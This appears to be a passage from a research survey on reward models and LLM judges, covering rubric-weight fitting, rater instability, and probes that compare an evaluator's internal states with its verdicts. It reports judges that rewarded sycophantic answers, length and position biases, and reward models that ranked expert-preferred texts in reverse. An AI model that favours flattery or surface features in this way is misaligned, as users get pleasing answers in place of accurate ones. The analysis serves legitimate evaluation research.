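Converting scores to percentages could produce some of this pattern by itself. If people split evenly between two choices, a model whose scores differ by 0.2 gives 55% and 45%, which looks well aligned, while a model whose scores differ by 3 gives 95% and 5%. Models that score all the choices nearly equally will agree best with the groups whose opinions are most evenly spread, regardless of what the models have learned about those groups.

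Survey answers also mix beliefs with values, as the two sides do in Stevenson's wage dispute. Someone may oppose a gun law because she values the freedom to own guns or because she doubts the law would save lives. Elle's tests for stereotypes have a similar problem. One item describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Without more evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A reward model that prefers "the Muslim" may represent a false belief about Muslims, and giving fairness more weight wouldn't necessarily correct that belief. The seven models showed stereotypes, though not the same ones.

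Elle also added prompts meant to steer the scores towards a target group's preferences, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. This isn't surprising, because following such a prompt means weighing the qualities of a response differently, and ordinary preference labels don't teach a reward model to do that on request. Supplying a source, by contrast, can change what an evaluator believes, as it did for the informed judges. The seven models date from around 2023, so newer ones may respond better to these prompts.

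### Fitting weights to graded answers

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, separated describing an answer from evaluating it. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 rubric items, such as one for overstated certainty and one for excessively harsh feedback. Each item has a definition and a scoring scale. They kept 89 items for their experiments, mostly those on which the test answers varied enough to be informative.

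Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, served as judges. Each judge graded a set of answers on the 89 items. It also received the full constitution and ranked the same answers, by picking the best one, then the best of the remainder, and so on. The researchers then fitted one weight β to each grade g, so that an answer's score is

r = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β₈₉g₈₉

At each step of the ranking, the probability that an answer is picked next is proportional to exp(r). When only two answers remain, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

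Suppose there are only two items, directness and risk. Answer A gets 3 for directness and 2 for risk, and answer B gets 1 and 0. With weights of +1 and −0.5, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the judge keeps ranking B first, fitting the weights to those rankings makes the weight on risk more negative. At −1.5, A's score falls to 0, below B's score of 1.

The researchers then changed some weights by hand and fine-tuned language models on the answers that scored highest. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made the models' answers more conservative, even on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the answers more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. If changing a weight has roughly the effect it should, that is some reason to treat the weights as more than a convenient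 summary of the rankings.

### Why sycophancy received a positive weight

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have a negative weight. It did for GPT-OSS, but its weight was close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. The fitting procedure uses only the judge's rankings and grades, not the constitution, so the positive weight means that Gemma tended to rank more sycophantic answers higher when their other grades were similar. Putting a principle in a judge's prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge's rankings will follow it.

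Gaebler and colleagues point out that earlier research found the same tendency in rewards learned from preferences, but don't establish why Gemma's rankings had it. Gemma may give agreement with the user more weight than the constitution allows, which would be a value error. But Gemma also had less information when ranking than when grading. To grade sycophancy, it could obtain a fresh answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and check whether the assessment changed. To rank answers, it had only the original prompt, the answers and the constitution. If a user says he likes a poem and the answer praises it, the praise may be honest or flattering, and Gemma may have been unable to tell which. Adding the fresh answer to the ranking prompt would test whether the missing information contributed to the tendency.

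The result could also be a statistical artifact. The fit estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and the weight on one grade depends on which related grades are in the formula. If Gemma's rankings favoured warm answers and no item measured warmth well, the fit could have attributed that preference to sycophancy.

The researchers also fitted a version with sign constraints. Desirable behaviours couldn't receive negative weights, undesirable ones couldn't receive positive weights, and the two items on political arguments were unconstrained. This prevents the score from rewarding sycophancy directly but doesn't create a penalty for it, because a weight that the rankings push upwards will usually stop at zero. In the paper's experiments, the constrained version gave qualitatively similar results to the original. The constraints also don't fix the size of a weight. If the intended weight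 is −3 and the fitted one is −0.2, the sign is right but most of the value error remains.

The researchers asked models to rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user said he liked it and once after he said he disliked it. Increasing an explicit penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models, including on a type of text left out of training. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy grades were imprecise. The penalty also applied to disagreeing with users for show, so a model couldn't avoid it just by contradicting them.

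### Grades as beliefs and weights as values

The weighted sum would be an expected utility if each grade were the probability of an outcome and each weight were the utility of that outcome. We could then split an error in the score into parts due to wrong grades, wrong weights and the interaction between them.

The weights represent the judge's values only if the grades represent the judge's own beliefs. Suppose experts grade the risk of many drugs correctly, and an evaluator gives harm a weight of −10 but always estimates the risk at half its true size. Fitting the evaluator's scores to the experts' grades would give harm a weight of −5, which would indicate a value error even though the evaluator's only mistake is about the facts. Gaebler and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same model to grade and rank. A judge that underestimates a risk will probably do so in both tasks, so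 the weight can still be correct. Comparing the judge's grades with the experts' grades would then measure its factual errors separately.

This depends on the written grades matching what drives the rankings. If a judge grades answer A as dangerous but ranks it as if it were safe, the fit will give danger a low weight. That low weight looks the same whether the judge has different values or didn't use what it knew when ranking.

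A reward model with a numerical head can't write grades, so researchers have to get them elsewhere. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) regressed the scores of open reward models on desired and undesired features of the answers. The models rewarded the desired features but were also notably sensitive to the undesired ones. Because the features don't come from the reward model, a small coefficient could mean that the model doesn't detect a feature or that it gives the feature little weight.

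Random errors in the grades also distort the weights. In an ordinary regression with one grade, if the grading errors vary as much as the property does, the fitted weight is half the true weight. The evaluator can therefore seem to barely value a property that is hard to grade.

A more basic difficulty is that many grades mix fact and value, as the label "harmful" does. Judging whether feedback is *excessively* harsh requires a view of how much harshness is appropriate, and the helpfulness item on whether an answer treats the user as an intelligent adult requires a similar value judgment. If two graders' values differ on such an item, the difference will appear in the grades and not in the weights. The items on political arguments are closer to plain description, because the grader only has to judge how fully an answer develops each side.

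Some values may not show up in the weights because no rubric item can express them. One item measured whether an answer treated people differently by gender or other traits, but not which group it favoured. The researchers altered job-recommendation rankings to favour stereotypical choices, such as recommending a job held mostly by women to a woman. Conventional reward models passed this bias on to the policies trained on the answers they selected, while the rubric-based ones passed on much less. This helps in training, but if a judge preferred stereotypical recommendations, its fitted weights might barely show it.

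### The labelled heads of ArmoRM

Some reward models have separately labelled components. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 19 heads. Each head predicts one kind of rating, such as correctness or honesty. People supplied some ratings and GPT-4 supplied others. A second network uses the prompt to set a weight for each head, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous. The researchers fitted these weights to preference pairs, with each weight at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1. Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity rating from each to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.

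A single forum study, which was not peer reviewed, gives a reason for caution about treating ArmoRM's heads as its beliefs and the weights as its values. The study tested each head alone, and a head passed if it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one at least 65% of the time. Only 1 of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. On RewardBench, a benchmark with subsets designed to test particular abilities, 17 passed. On HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate answers on five attributes, 18 passed.

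The verbosity head scored the chosen answer higher in only 39% of the hh-rlhf pairs. But on HelpSteer2 pairs selected to differ in verbosity and little else, it scored the more verbose answer higher 95% of the time. A head can therefore track its property well and still poorly predict which answer people prefer overall. The heads also overlap. On pairs selected to differ in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, while the heads that the study called "safety" and "engagement" were right 71% and 72% of the time.

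However, the study appears to have mislabelled some of the heads. The model's documentation page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists no head for engagement, relevance, depth or harmlessness, although the study reports results for all four. "Readability" was the only head that passed on hh-rlhf, but the only readability head listed is for computer code. The page does list the five HelpSteer attributes, but ArmoRM learned them from the original HelpSteer ratings, so its success on HelpSteer2 is not a fully independent test.

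The hh-rlhf result is also hard to interpret. In part of that dataset raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the rest the less harmful one. The study used the first 800 pairs rather than a random sample. If most of them came from the harmlessness part, a good helpfulness head could easily score the rejected answer higher, because harmful answers often do more of what the user asked. The count of 1 in 19 is therefore weak evidence that the heads are faulty. The mix-up over names does show how easily someone can misread a component by trusting its label.

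### Raters without stable preferences

Measuring value error requires a standard, which developers usually take from human labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect a genuine preference. Survey researchers have known of this problem since at least 1964, when Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

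Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, though the requests differed mainly in wording.

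The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by 15 points or more. They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Four looked like confusion or careless reading, and one looked like a genuine view that hadn't settled. These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most labels are non-attitudes.

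The Bradley-Terry formula can treat inconsistent choices as a weak preference. If someone prefers answer A in 75% of comparisons, a reward model can learn that they weakly prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences, but not for ratings of a routine greeting, which carry no information about values, or for choices that depend on wording or order. In those cases, more labels would teach the reward model the effect of the wording.

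Inconsistency can also shift the standard in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests an average of 13.2 points less harmful than the other half did. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority label switched between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of requests. A reward model that had matched the original majority on every request would then be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of them.

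The filtered majority isn't necessarily a better standard. Someone who rates almost every request between 90 and 100 will rarely give ratings that differ by 15 points, so the measure may favour people who see harm in almost every request. Filtering also removes a more permissive group, some of whom may sincerely hold those views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

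Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, but their labels will differ even if they value information and support equally.

Developers could estimate how stable their standard is by having raters rate a small share of the items twice, with some reworded the second time. For three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. If a rater's own ratings of a request vary that much, a 20-point difference between a reward model and one of those ratings doesn't show that the model has different values.

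## How much better internal states predict the right answer than the verdict does

Researchers look for unused knowledge directly by measuring the internal-output gap, which is the accuracy of a probe on the evaluator's internal states minus the accuracy of the evaluator's verdicts. They use this measurement because showing an evaluator the relevant facts doesn't reveal whether it already had them.

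### Taking the measurement

Suppose people have labelled the better answer in each of 500 pairs. A researcher runs a judge on every pair and saves its verdict and its activations just before it writes the verdict. Many judges favour an answer because of its position, so the researcher runs each pair in both orders and averages the results.

The researcher then trains a probe on 400 of the pairs, tests it on the other 100, and repeats this with different test pairs until all 500 have been tested. If the verdict matches the human label on 300 pairs and the probe matches it on 375, the gap is 75% − 60%, or 15 percentage points.

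The labels define the "right answer" in this measurement. If every rater had overlooked the heart condition, a good probe would learn to repeat their mistake, and a judge that correctly chose answer B would appear to have a gap between its internal states and its verdict. The gap is evidence of unused knowledge only to the extent that the labels match what the evaluator should conclude.

The comparison also favours the probe, which is trained on hundreds of labels, while the verdict uses none. If a judge picked the worse answer every time, a probe that reversed its verdicts would score 100%, giving a gap of 100 points, even though the verdicts contained all the necessary information.

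### Fifty judges on LLMBar

Mukherjee and Sitaram measured the gap in 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families, mainly on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answers look better. When each pair of answers was shown in only one order, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both orders lowered this to 45.6%, because position bias had been partly hiding a length bias. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part of LLMBar, so most of them can compare answers well when the worse one doesn't look better.

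The researchers trained two kinds of probe. The first uses the *logit lens*, which applies the judge's own final step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This gives one number per layer, so for a judge with 40 layers the probe learns 40 weights and a constant. This probe reached 0.758. The second uses the residual stream, the main list of activations that each layer reads and updates, compressed to 48 numbers. It reached 0.846.

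A rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 0.799 on this benchmark, so a probe could do well just by detecting length in the activations. To control for this, the researchers used a linear formula to predict the activations from nine surface features, such as length, position and formatting. They subtracted these predictions and trained the probes on what was left. The residual-stream probe then scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 when they shuffled the labels to remove any real pattern.

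The surface features therefore account for 16 of the gap's 39 points, leaving 23. Reversing all the verdicts would raise their accuracy only to 0.544, so the reversal problem can't explain the remainder either. A second control gave a similar result on a subset of pairs balanced for length, where the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict 0.482.

Both controls are imperfect. Subtracting a linear prediction can leave nonlinear effects of length, and the nine features omit some superficial traits, such as a confident tone. The subtraction may also remove real information about quality if better answers in the data are shorter. The 0.686 figure is therefore better treated as evidence that something beyond the measured features can be decoded than as an estimate of how much the judges know.

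### Eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the measurement on seven other sets of answer pairs. For each set they also calculated a *surface-confound score*, the accuracy of a classifier given only the answers' lengths. A score near 0.5 means length doesn't help predict which answer people prefer.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Logit-lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
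|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
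| hh-rlhf | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 0.117 for the logit-lens probe over the verdict from a single order. The probe does better on all eight benchmarks and in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, and its average gain is positive in all 21 model families. These results are too consistent to come from a few unusual judges.

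But the probe uses both orders, so it is fairer to compare it with the verdict from both orders, which requires no labels or access to activations. This comparison reduces the average gain to 0.069 for the logit-lens probe and 0.096 for the residual-stream probe. Most of the remaining gain comes from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where the residual-stream probe gains 0.390 and 0.223. On the other six benchmarks it gains 0.026 on average, and on hh-rlhf it does slightly worse than the verdict.

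JudgeBench matters most for questions about knowledge because judges must tell correct answers from incorrect ones on hard questions. The verdicts from both orders score 0.545 there, and the two probes score 0.540 and 0.548. Either these judges' internal states don't encode which answers are correct, or they encode it in a form that neither probe can read. A large gap on LLMBar is therefore weak evidence that a judge has unused knowledge of medicine or law.

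### Predicting where the gap will appear

The eight benchmarks fall in nearly the same order whether ranked by surface-confound score or by gain, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when they drop any one benchmark, and doesn't change when they account for the judges' accuracy. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run with a correlation of 0.95, but the second run used the same eight benchmarks, so it tests whether the measurements are stable and not whether the rule holds for new data. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading a judge's activations when the score is above about 0.75.

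The researchers think surface features mislead the judge's output while better information remains in its internal states. But the same correlation could appear because, where length predicts the labels, a probe trained on those labels can do well by using length, whether or not the judge knows anything else. RewardBench 2 shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Surface features alone predict its labels with an accuracy of 0.980, and after the researchers removed them, a probe did only 0.086 better than with shuffled labels. If shuffled labels give about 0.5, as they do on LLMBar, the probe's accuracy was roughly 0.59, below the verdict's 0.684. But removing features that almost determine the label would also remove most of any real signal, so this control doesn't show whether the gain on RewardBench 2 is mostly length or mostly knowledge.

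The researchers also tested a setting where, by their account, the probes shouldn't help. When a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, no second answer can win by being longer or coming first. They used 80 human scores from each of two existing collections of answers in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha. As predicted, the probes didn't help; their correlations with the human scores were 0.017 and −0.053.

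However, the judges' own scores had correlations of −0.006 and 0.013, no better than random scoring. So this wasn't a case where the scores already conveyed the information in the judges' internal states. The judges may have been unable to assess these answers at all, or 80 examples may have been too few to train a probe. The result matches the prediction but does little to support the reasoning behind it.

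Internal signals have also proved useful when judges rate single answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compares the rating a judge prints with ratings derived from its internal signals, including an average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gives each. Suppose a judge prints a 4 for two answers. For the first it gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and for the second it gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted ratings are 4.2 and 3.8, even though the printed ratings are the same. Some of the information that seems to be present only in the activations can therefore also be in the output probabilities, and be lost when the judge prints a single rating. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, probes in that work helped specifically where the output probabilities were badly calibrated, an error that a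 score based on length would not capture.

The choice of labels matters for single ratings too. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained probes on small language models, one with 1.7 billion parameters, to rate answers to reasoning problems. The probes did much better than prompting the same models. But the target was a stronger judge's ratings, not human labels or verified solutions, so a probe that matches those ratings will also reproduce the judge's mistakes.

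### Probes that need few labels or none

If a probe finds the better answer without training on labels, its advantage can't come from the labels. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such a probe alongside one trained on labels. They gave a model each comparison twice, once followed by a statement that the better item was Choice 1 and once by a statement that it was Choice 2. They recorded the activations at the final "1" or "2", subtracted the average for each ending, and took the difference between the two.

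Everything the two prompts share cancels out in this difference. Maiya and colleagues expected the largest remaining variation to be whether the statement agrees with what the model has learned. Their unsupervised probe is the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. A principal component has no built-in sign, but a handful of labelled examples is enough to determine which end means "better". The supervised probe was trained on the same differences using human labels.

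They tested models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters on six datasets, three on the quality of summaries and stories and three on common sense. The baseline was the model's ordinary choice, averaged over both orders of the options. The unsupervised probe beat this baseline for every model except the smallest. The supervised probe did better still on most tasks, and for the Gemma 2 models it also beat fine-tuning on the same 5,000 examples.

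The main weakness of training probes on adversarial labels is that the probes can learn that shorter answers tend to win. Maiya and colleagues avoided this on LLMBar by training probes only on the ordinary parts of the benchmark and testing them on the adversarial parts. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probes and the prompted verdicts all did worse on the adversarial parts, but the probes' performance fell less on all but one of those parts.

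The unsupervised probes also carried over from one task to another. For the same model, a probe fitted on any of the other five datasets picked the sensible ending to a short story with an F1 score of 0.98 or 0.99. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Supervised probes from the other datasets scored between 0.71 and 0.99. The unsupervised probes therefore detect something that isn't specific to one set of labels. Further tests, such as running a successful probe on unfamiliar facts, are needed to tell whether it only reads what the evaluator knows or adds information of its own.

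### Decodable, influential and used

A gap between the probe's accuracy and the verdict's establishes only that the preference can be decoded from the activations, the weakest of the three claims that Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish. For the drug question, a probe that detects the danger is enough to establish this. The second claim is that the activations influence the verdict, which is true if editing them changes it. The third is that the judge used its representation of the danger. This requires more evidence, because an edit can change the verdict without changing that representation. Their experiments establish the first two claims but not the third.

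To test influence, they intervened on 41 of the 50 judges using *patching*. They ran each judge on a pair of answers, then on the same pair in the opposite order. Next, they copied one layer's activations from the second run into the first, at the position just before the verdict, and let the first run finish. They did this at ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the earliest depth at which most verdicts flipped.

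The median was 58% of the way through the network, or around layer 19 of 32. The final verdict wasn't decodable with the logit lens until 91% of the way through, around layer 29. The order was the same in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. So the middle layers contain enough information to determine the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't decode. The layer numbers are approximate because the ten depths measured are widely spaced.

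Patching copies everything at that position, including which answer came first, so it doesn't show that the information about human preference changed the verdict. The depth at which patching worked also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a judge gained from the probe, which suggests caution about linking the two findings.

The researchers also traced position bias to particular attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. Switching off the heads most responsible reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also halved the bias on others. The researchers also found a direction in each judge's activations that tracks length, and removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

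Yet removing the length direction alone didn't improve agreement with human labels, so the length bias and the failure to use better information seem to be partly separate problems. In the drug example, this would be like stopping the evaluator from rewarding a confident tone and finding that its choices were no safer.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that such biases can be identified in a judge's activations. Across seven judges and nine benchmarks, ordinary inputs produced activations in a compact region, while inputs that triggered a bias shifted the activations along a few directions specific to that type of bias.

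Finding which components matter requires intervening on them. A popular shortcut, direct logit attribution, estimates how much each component adds directly to the output. Across the 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that its rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of switching components off. They attribute the mismatch to indirect effects, which pass through other components before reaching the output. These made up 82% of the effect of the biases they studied.

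The most direct test of whether models use the probe's direction is in an appendix to Maiya and colleagues' paper. They removed the direction from the activations at the final position in every layer, then asked for verdicts as before. In five Gemma and Llama models, the F1 score on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.03. They take this as evidence that the models do not use the direction when they evaluate answers.

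We would expect that result if the judge fails to use knowledge it represents, but the result doesn't prove that this is happening. As Maiya and colleagues point out, several different directions may support equally good classifiers, so the judge could be relying on one they left in place. Their probe also reads activations after the prompt has stated a choice, so it might reflect how the model assesses a choice already made, while a different process produces the verdict.

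### Reward models with a numerical head

Almost all of this evidence concerns judges. Reward models share some of the surface biases that, in judges, accompany large gaps between how well internal states and verdicts predict the right answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. But a biased score doesn't show that the model has better information internally.

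Mukherjee and Sitaram included nine reward models but reported few results for them. In an appendix, they report that the reward read from a middle layer had a Spearman correlation of 0.355 with the human label, compared with 0.055 for the final score. They don't give results for individual models or with surface features removed. A correlation of 0.055 is also oddly low for models trained to predict preferences, though pooling answers to different prompts might explain it. These figures are too limited to replace the full experiment on reward models, but they are a reason to run it.

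Nadaf applied the final head to each layer of two reward models and recorded the first layer where the score difference between the chosen and rejected answers reached half its final size. This shows how the score forms across layers, but not whether an earlier layer ranks the answers better than the final one.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced MRMBench, the largest set of probes on reward models, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and trained six linear classifiers on the activations that feed its head, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each classifier had roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples.

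In the easier version, with two labels per property, an 8-billion-parameter model called GPM had the best average, 79.6%. It reached 90.9% for harmlessness and 72.6% for correctness. The baseline listed for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2%, so most of what the probes found in GPM could also be decoded from Llama. The averages may overstate what the probes found, because some labels are easy to guess. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that about nine in ten test answers had the same label and the probes learned to predict it every time.

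MRMBench measures decodability but doesn't compare the probes with the model's own score, so it doesn't give an internal-output gap. Its choice of layer is still useful, because the probes use the same list h to which the head applies its weights w. If a linear probe can find harm in h, the head could penalise harm with different weights and no change to the rest of the network. The probe results don't show whether the existing weights already do this.

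Wang and colleagues use distances between activations to infer what a reward model's score relies on. They average the activations of answers with each label, then measure how far a new answer's activations are from these averages. If the answer is close to the averages for harmlessness, they conclude that its reward relies more on that property. But the distance depends only on the activations h, not on the weights w that convert them into a score. Two reward models with identical activations and opposite weights would have the same distances, although one would reward harmless answers and the other would penalise them. The method describes what the model represents about an answer, but learning what affects the score would require an intervention or an inspection of the weights.

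They also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and trained a policy on each model's scores. For every property, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often an automatic evaluation, the usual stand-in for human judgement, favoured the policy. More preference data could improve both the activations and the head, so the correlation doesn't show that the decodable information helped. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* feeds a reward model's activations directly into policy training.

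*JudgeBreak* compares probes with reward models and judges in 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety. Probes on the language model Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1%, while the best reward model or unoptimised GPT-5.4 judge averaged 70.1%. The probes came first in 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average depends on large wins in some areas. Choosing the right layer added 8 points on average, about as much as the probes' lead.

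The 8-point difference compares probes on Qwen with the outputs of separate reward models, so it doesn't measure a gap between one model's internal states and its own outputs. Qwen may encode information that the reward models don't. Unlike the reward models, the probes were also trained on labels for each task. Measuring the gap would require comparing probes on a reward model with that same model's scores.

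*JudgeBreak* tested probes and reward models on creative writing that experts had rated on 14 aspects of quality. Probes picked the text the experts preferred 96% of the time, but the reward models did so only 11% to 15% of the time, so they usually preferred the text the experts thought worse. Reversing their choices would give 85% to 89%. The scores therefore contain most of the information needed to predict the experts' preferences, but rank the texts in reverse. This looks more like a difference in values than missing or unused knowledge, because the reward models respond to something that distinguishes the texts and reward what the experts dislike. However, they could also get these results by rewarding a surface feature that the experts' favourites happen to lack.

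*JudgeBreak* also shows that unreliable labels limit measured accuracy. On cross-cultural ratings from PRISM and creativity ratings from Chatbot Arena, where annotators disagree, no method exceeded 57% accuracy. If people don't agree on which answer is better, a small gap between internal states and the verdict is weak evidence about what the evaluator represents.

### Hidden factual knowledge

Preference labels mix facts with taste, so they are a blunt tool for finding unused facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied facts alone. They tested language models that answer questions, not evaluators, but their definitions apply to both. For a question with some correct and some incorrect candidate answers, they define a model's knowledge as

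K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

K depends on the method used to score each answer. *External* knowledge is K measured with a score that uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. *Internal* knowledge is K measured with a score that can use the activations, and Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe for this. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if its average K is higher for the internal score than for the best external score, by more than chance would explain.

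One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, three of which named BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The probability of "True" ranked five correctly (0.625), and the probe ranked all eight correctly (1.0).

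The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the probe's training questions out of the test questions, so that the probe couldn't learn the tested facts during training. Internal K was higher than the best external K in all three models, by 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 40%. These are relative increases, so a 40% gap could mean a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

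For 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also measure accuracy as the share of pairs ranked correctly, so their results can be roughly compared with Llama's. Averaged over their eight benchmarks, the residual-stream probe improves on the verdict from both orders by 15% in relative terms, close to the figure for Llama. But the Llama result came from questions with definite answers, while most of the judges' gain came from two benchmarks where length predicts the label.

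Asking a model to check an answer gave the best external score in every setting, which explains why Llama's gap was so small. Judges do something similar when they give a verdict, so their verdicts may already express some of the knowledge that a model leaves out when it answers questions. The size of a gap therefore depends on how hard the researchers tried to get a good output.

One comparison by Mukherjee and Sitaram comes closer to Gekhman and colleagues' standard. Across six judges and four benchmarks, the ordinary verdict scored 0.568 and a probe trained on 256 labels scored 0.682. A prompt telling the judges to ignore length and position raised the verdict's score to 0.617, which cut the gap from 11.4 points to 6.5. The probe still led the prompted verdict by about 17 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but it had no lead on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

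## Whether the recovered knowledge belongs to the evaluator or to the probe

A probe trained on preference labels can be more accurate than an evaluator's verdict even if the evaluator has no unused knowledge. The labels reflect how much each fact matters to the raters, and the probe learns this weighting. Some or all of its advantage may therefore come from correcting the evaluator's values.

Suppose an evaluator correctly represents answer A's drug as having a 0.2 chance of relief and a 0.8 chance of harm, and fully uses those estimates, but assigns +10 to relief and only −1 to harm. It scores A at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, above answer B at 0. A researcher then trains a probe on the same activations, using labels from well-informed raters who assign −10 to harm. The probe learns to give harm the raters' weight, so it scores A at −6 and ranks it below B. This counts as an internal-output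 gap because the probe ranks the answers correctly and the evaluator doesn't, even though the evaluator's score already used all its knowledge about the drug.

Labels can also teach the probe facts. Suppose the evaluator's activations encode a drug's name but nothing about its risks, and the training set contains fifty answers recommending the drug to people with heart conditions, all of which the raters rejected. The probe learns to give such answers low scores. It will do well on test answers about the same drug, even though the evaluator had no information about the danger.

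*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes to extend preference labels to unlabelled examples, and concludes that pretrained models already encode preference information. But the probes could work equally well if the models encoded only facts about the answers, and the preferences came from the labels.

### Checks on what the labels teach

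One remedy is to train the probe on labels that record only whether an answer is correct. *LUMOS* (2026) does this with one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. The probe can't learn the raters' priorities from these labels because they don't record how much correctness should matter relative to a friendly tone. It can still learn facts from them if the test questions overlap with the training questions.

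Researchers often also report a probe trained on shuffled labels. If that probe still beats guessing on test items, something is wrong with the experiment, such as test items leaking into the training set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that task, the shuffled-label probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones reached almost 100%. Mukherjee and Sitaram reported a shuffled-label result of 0.507 on LLMBar, which is also close to chance. But shuffling removes the labels' information about both values and facts, so a probe that only corrected the weight on harm would also pass this check.

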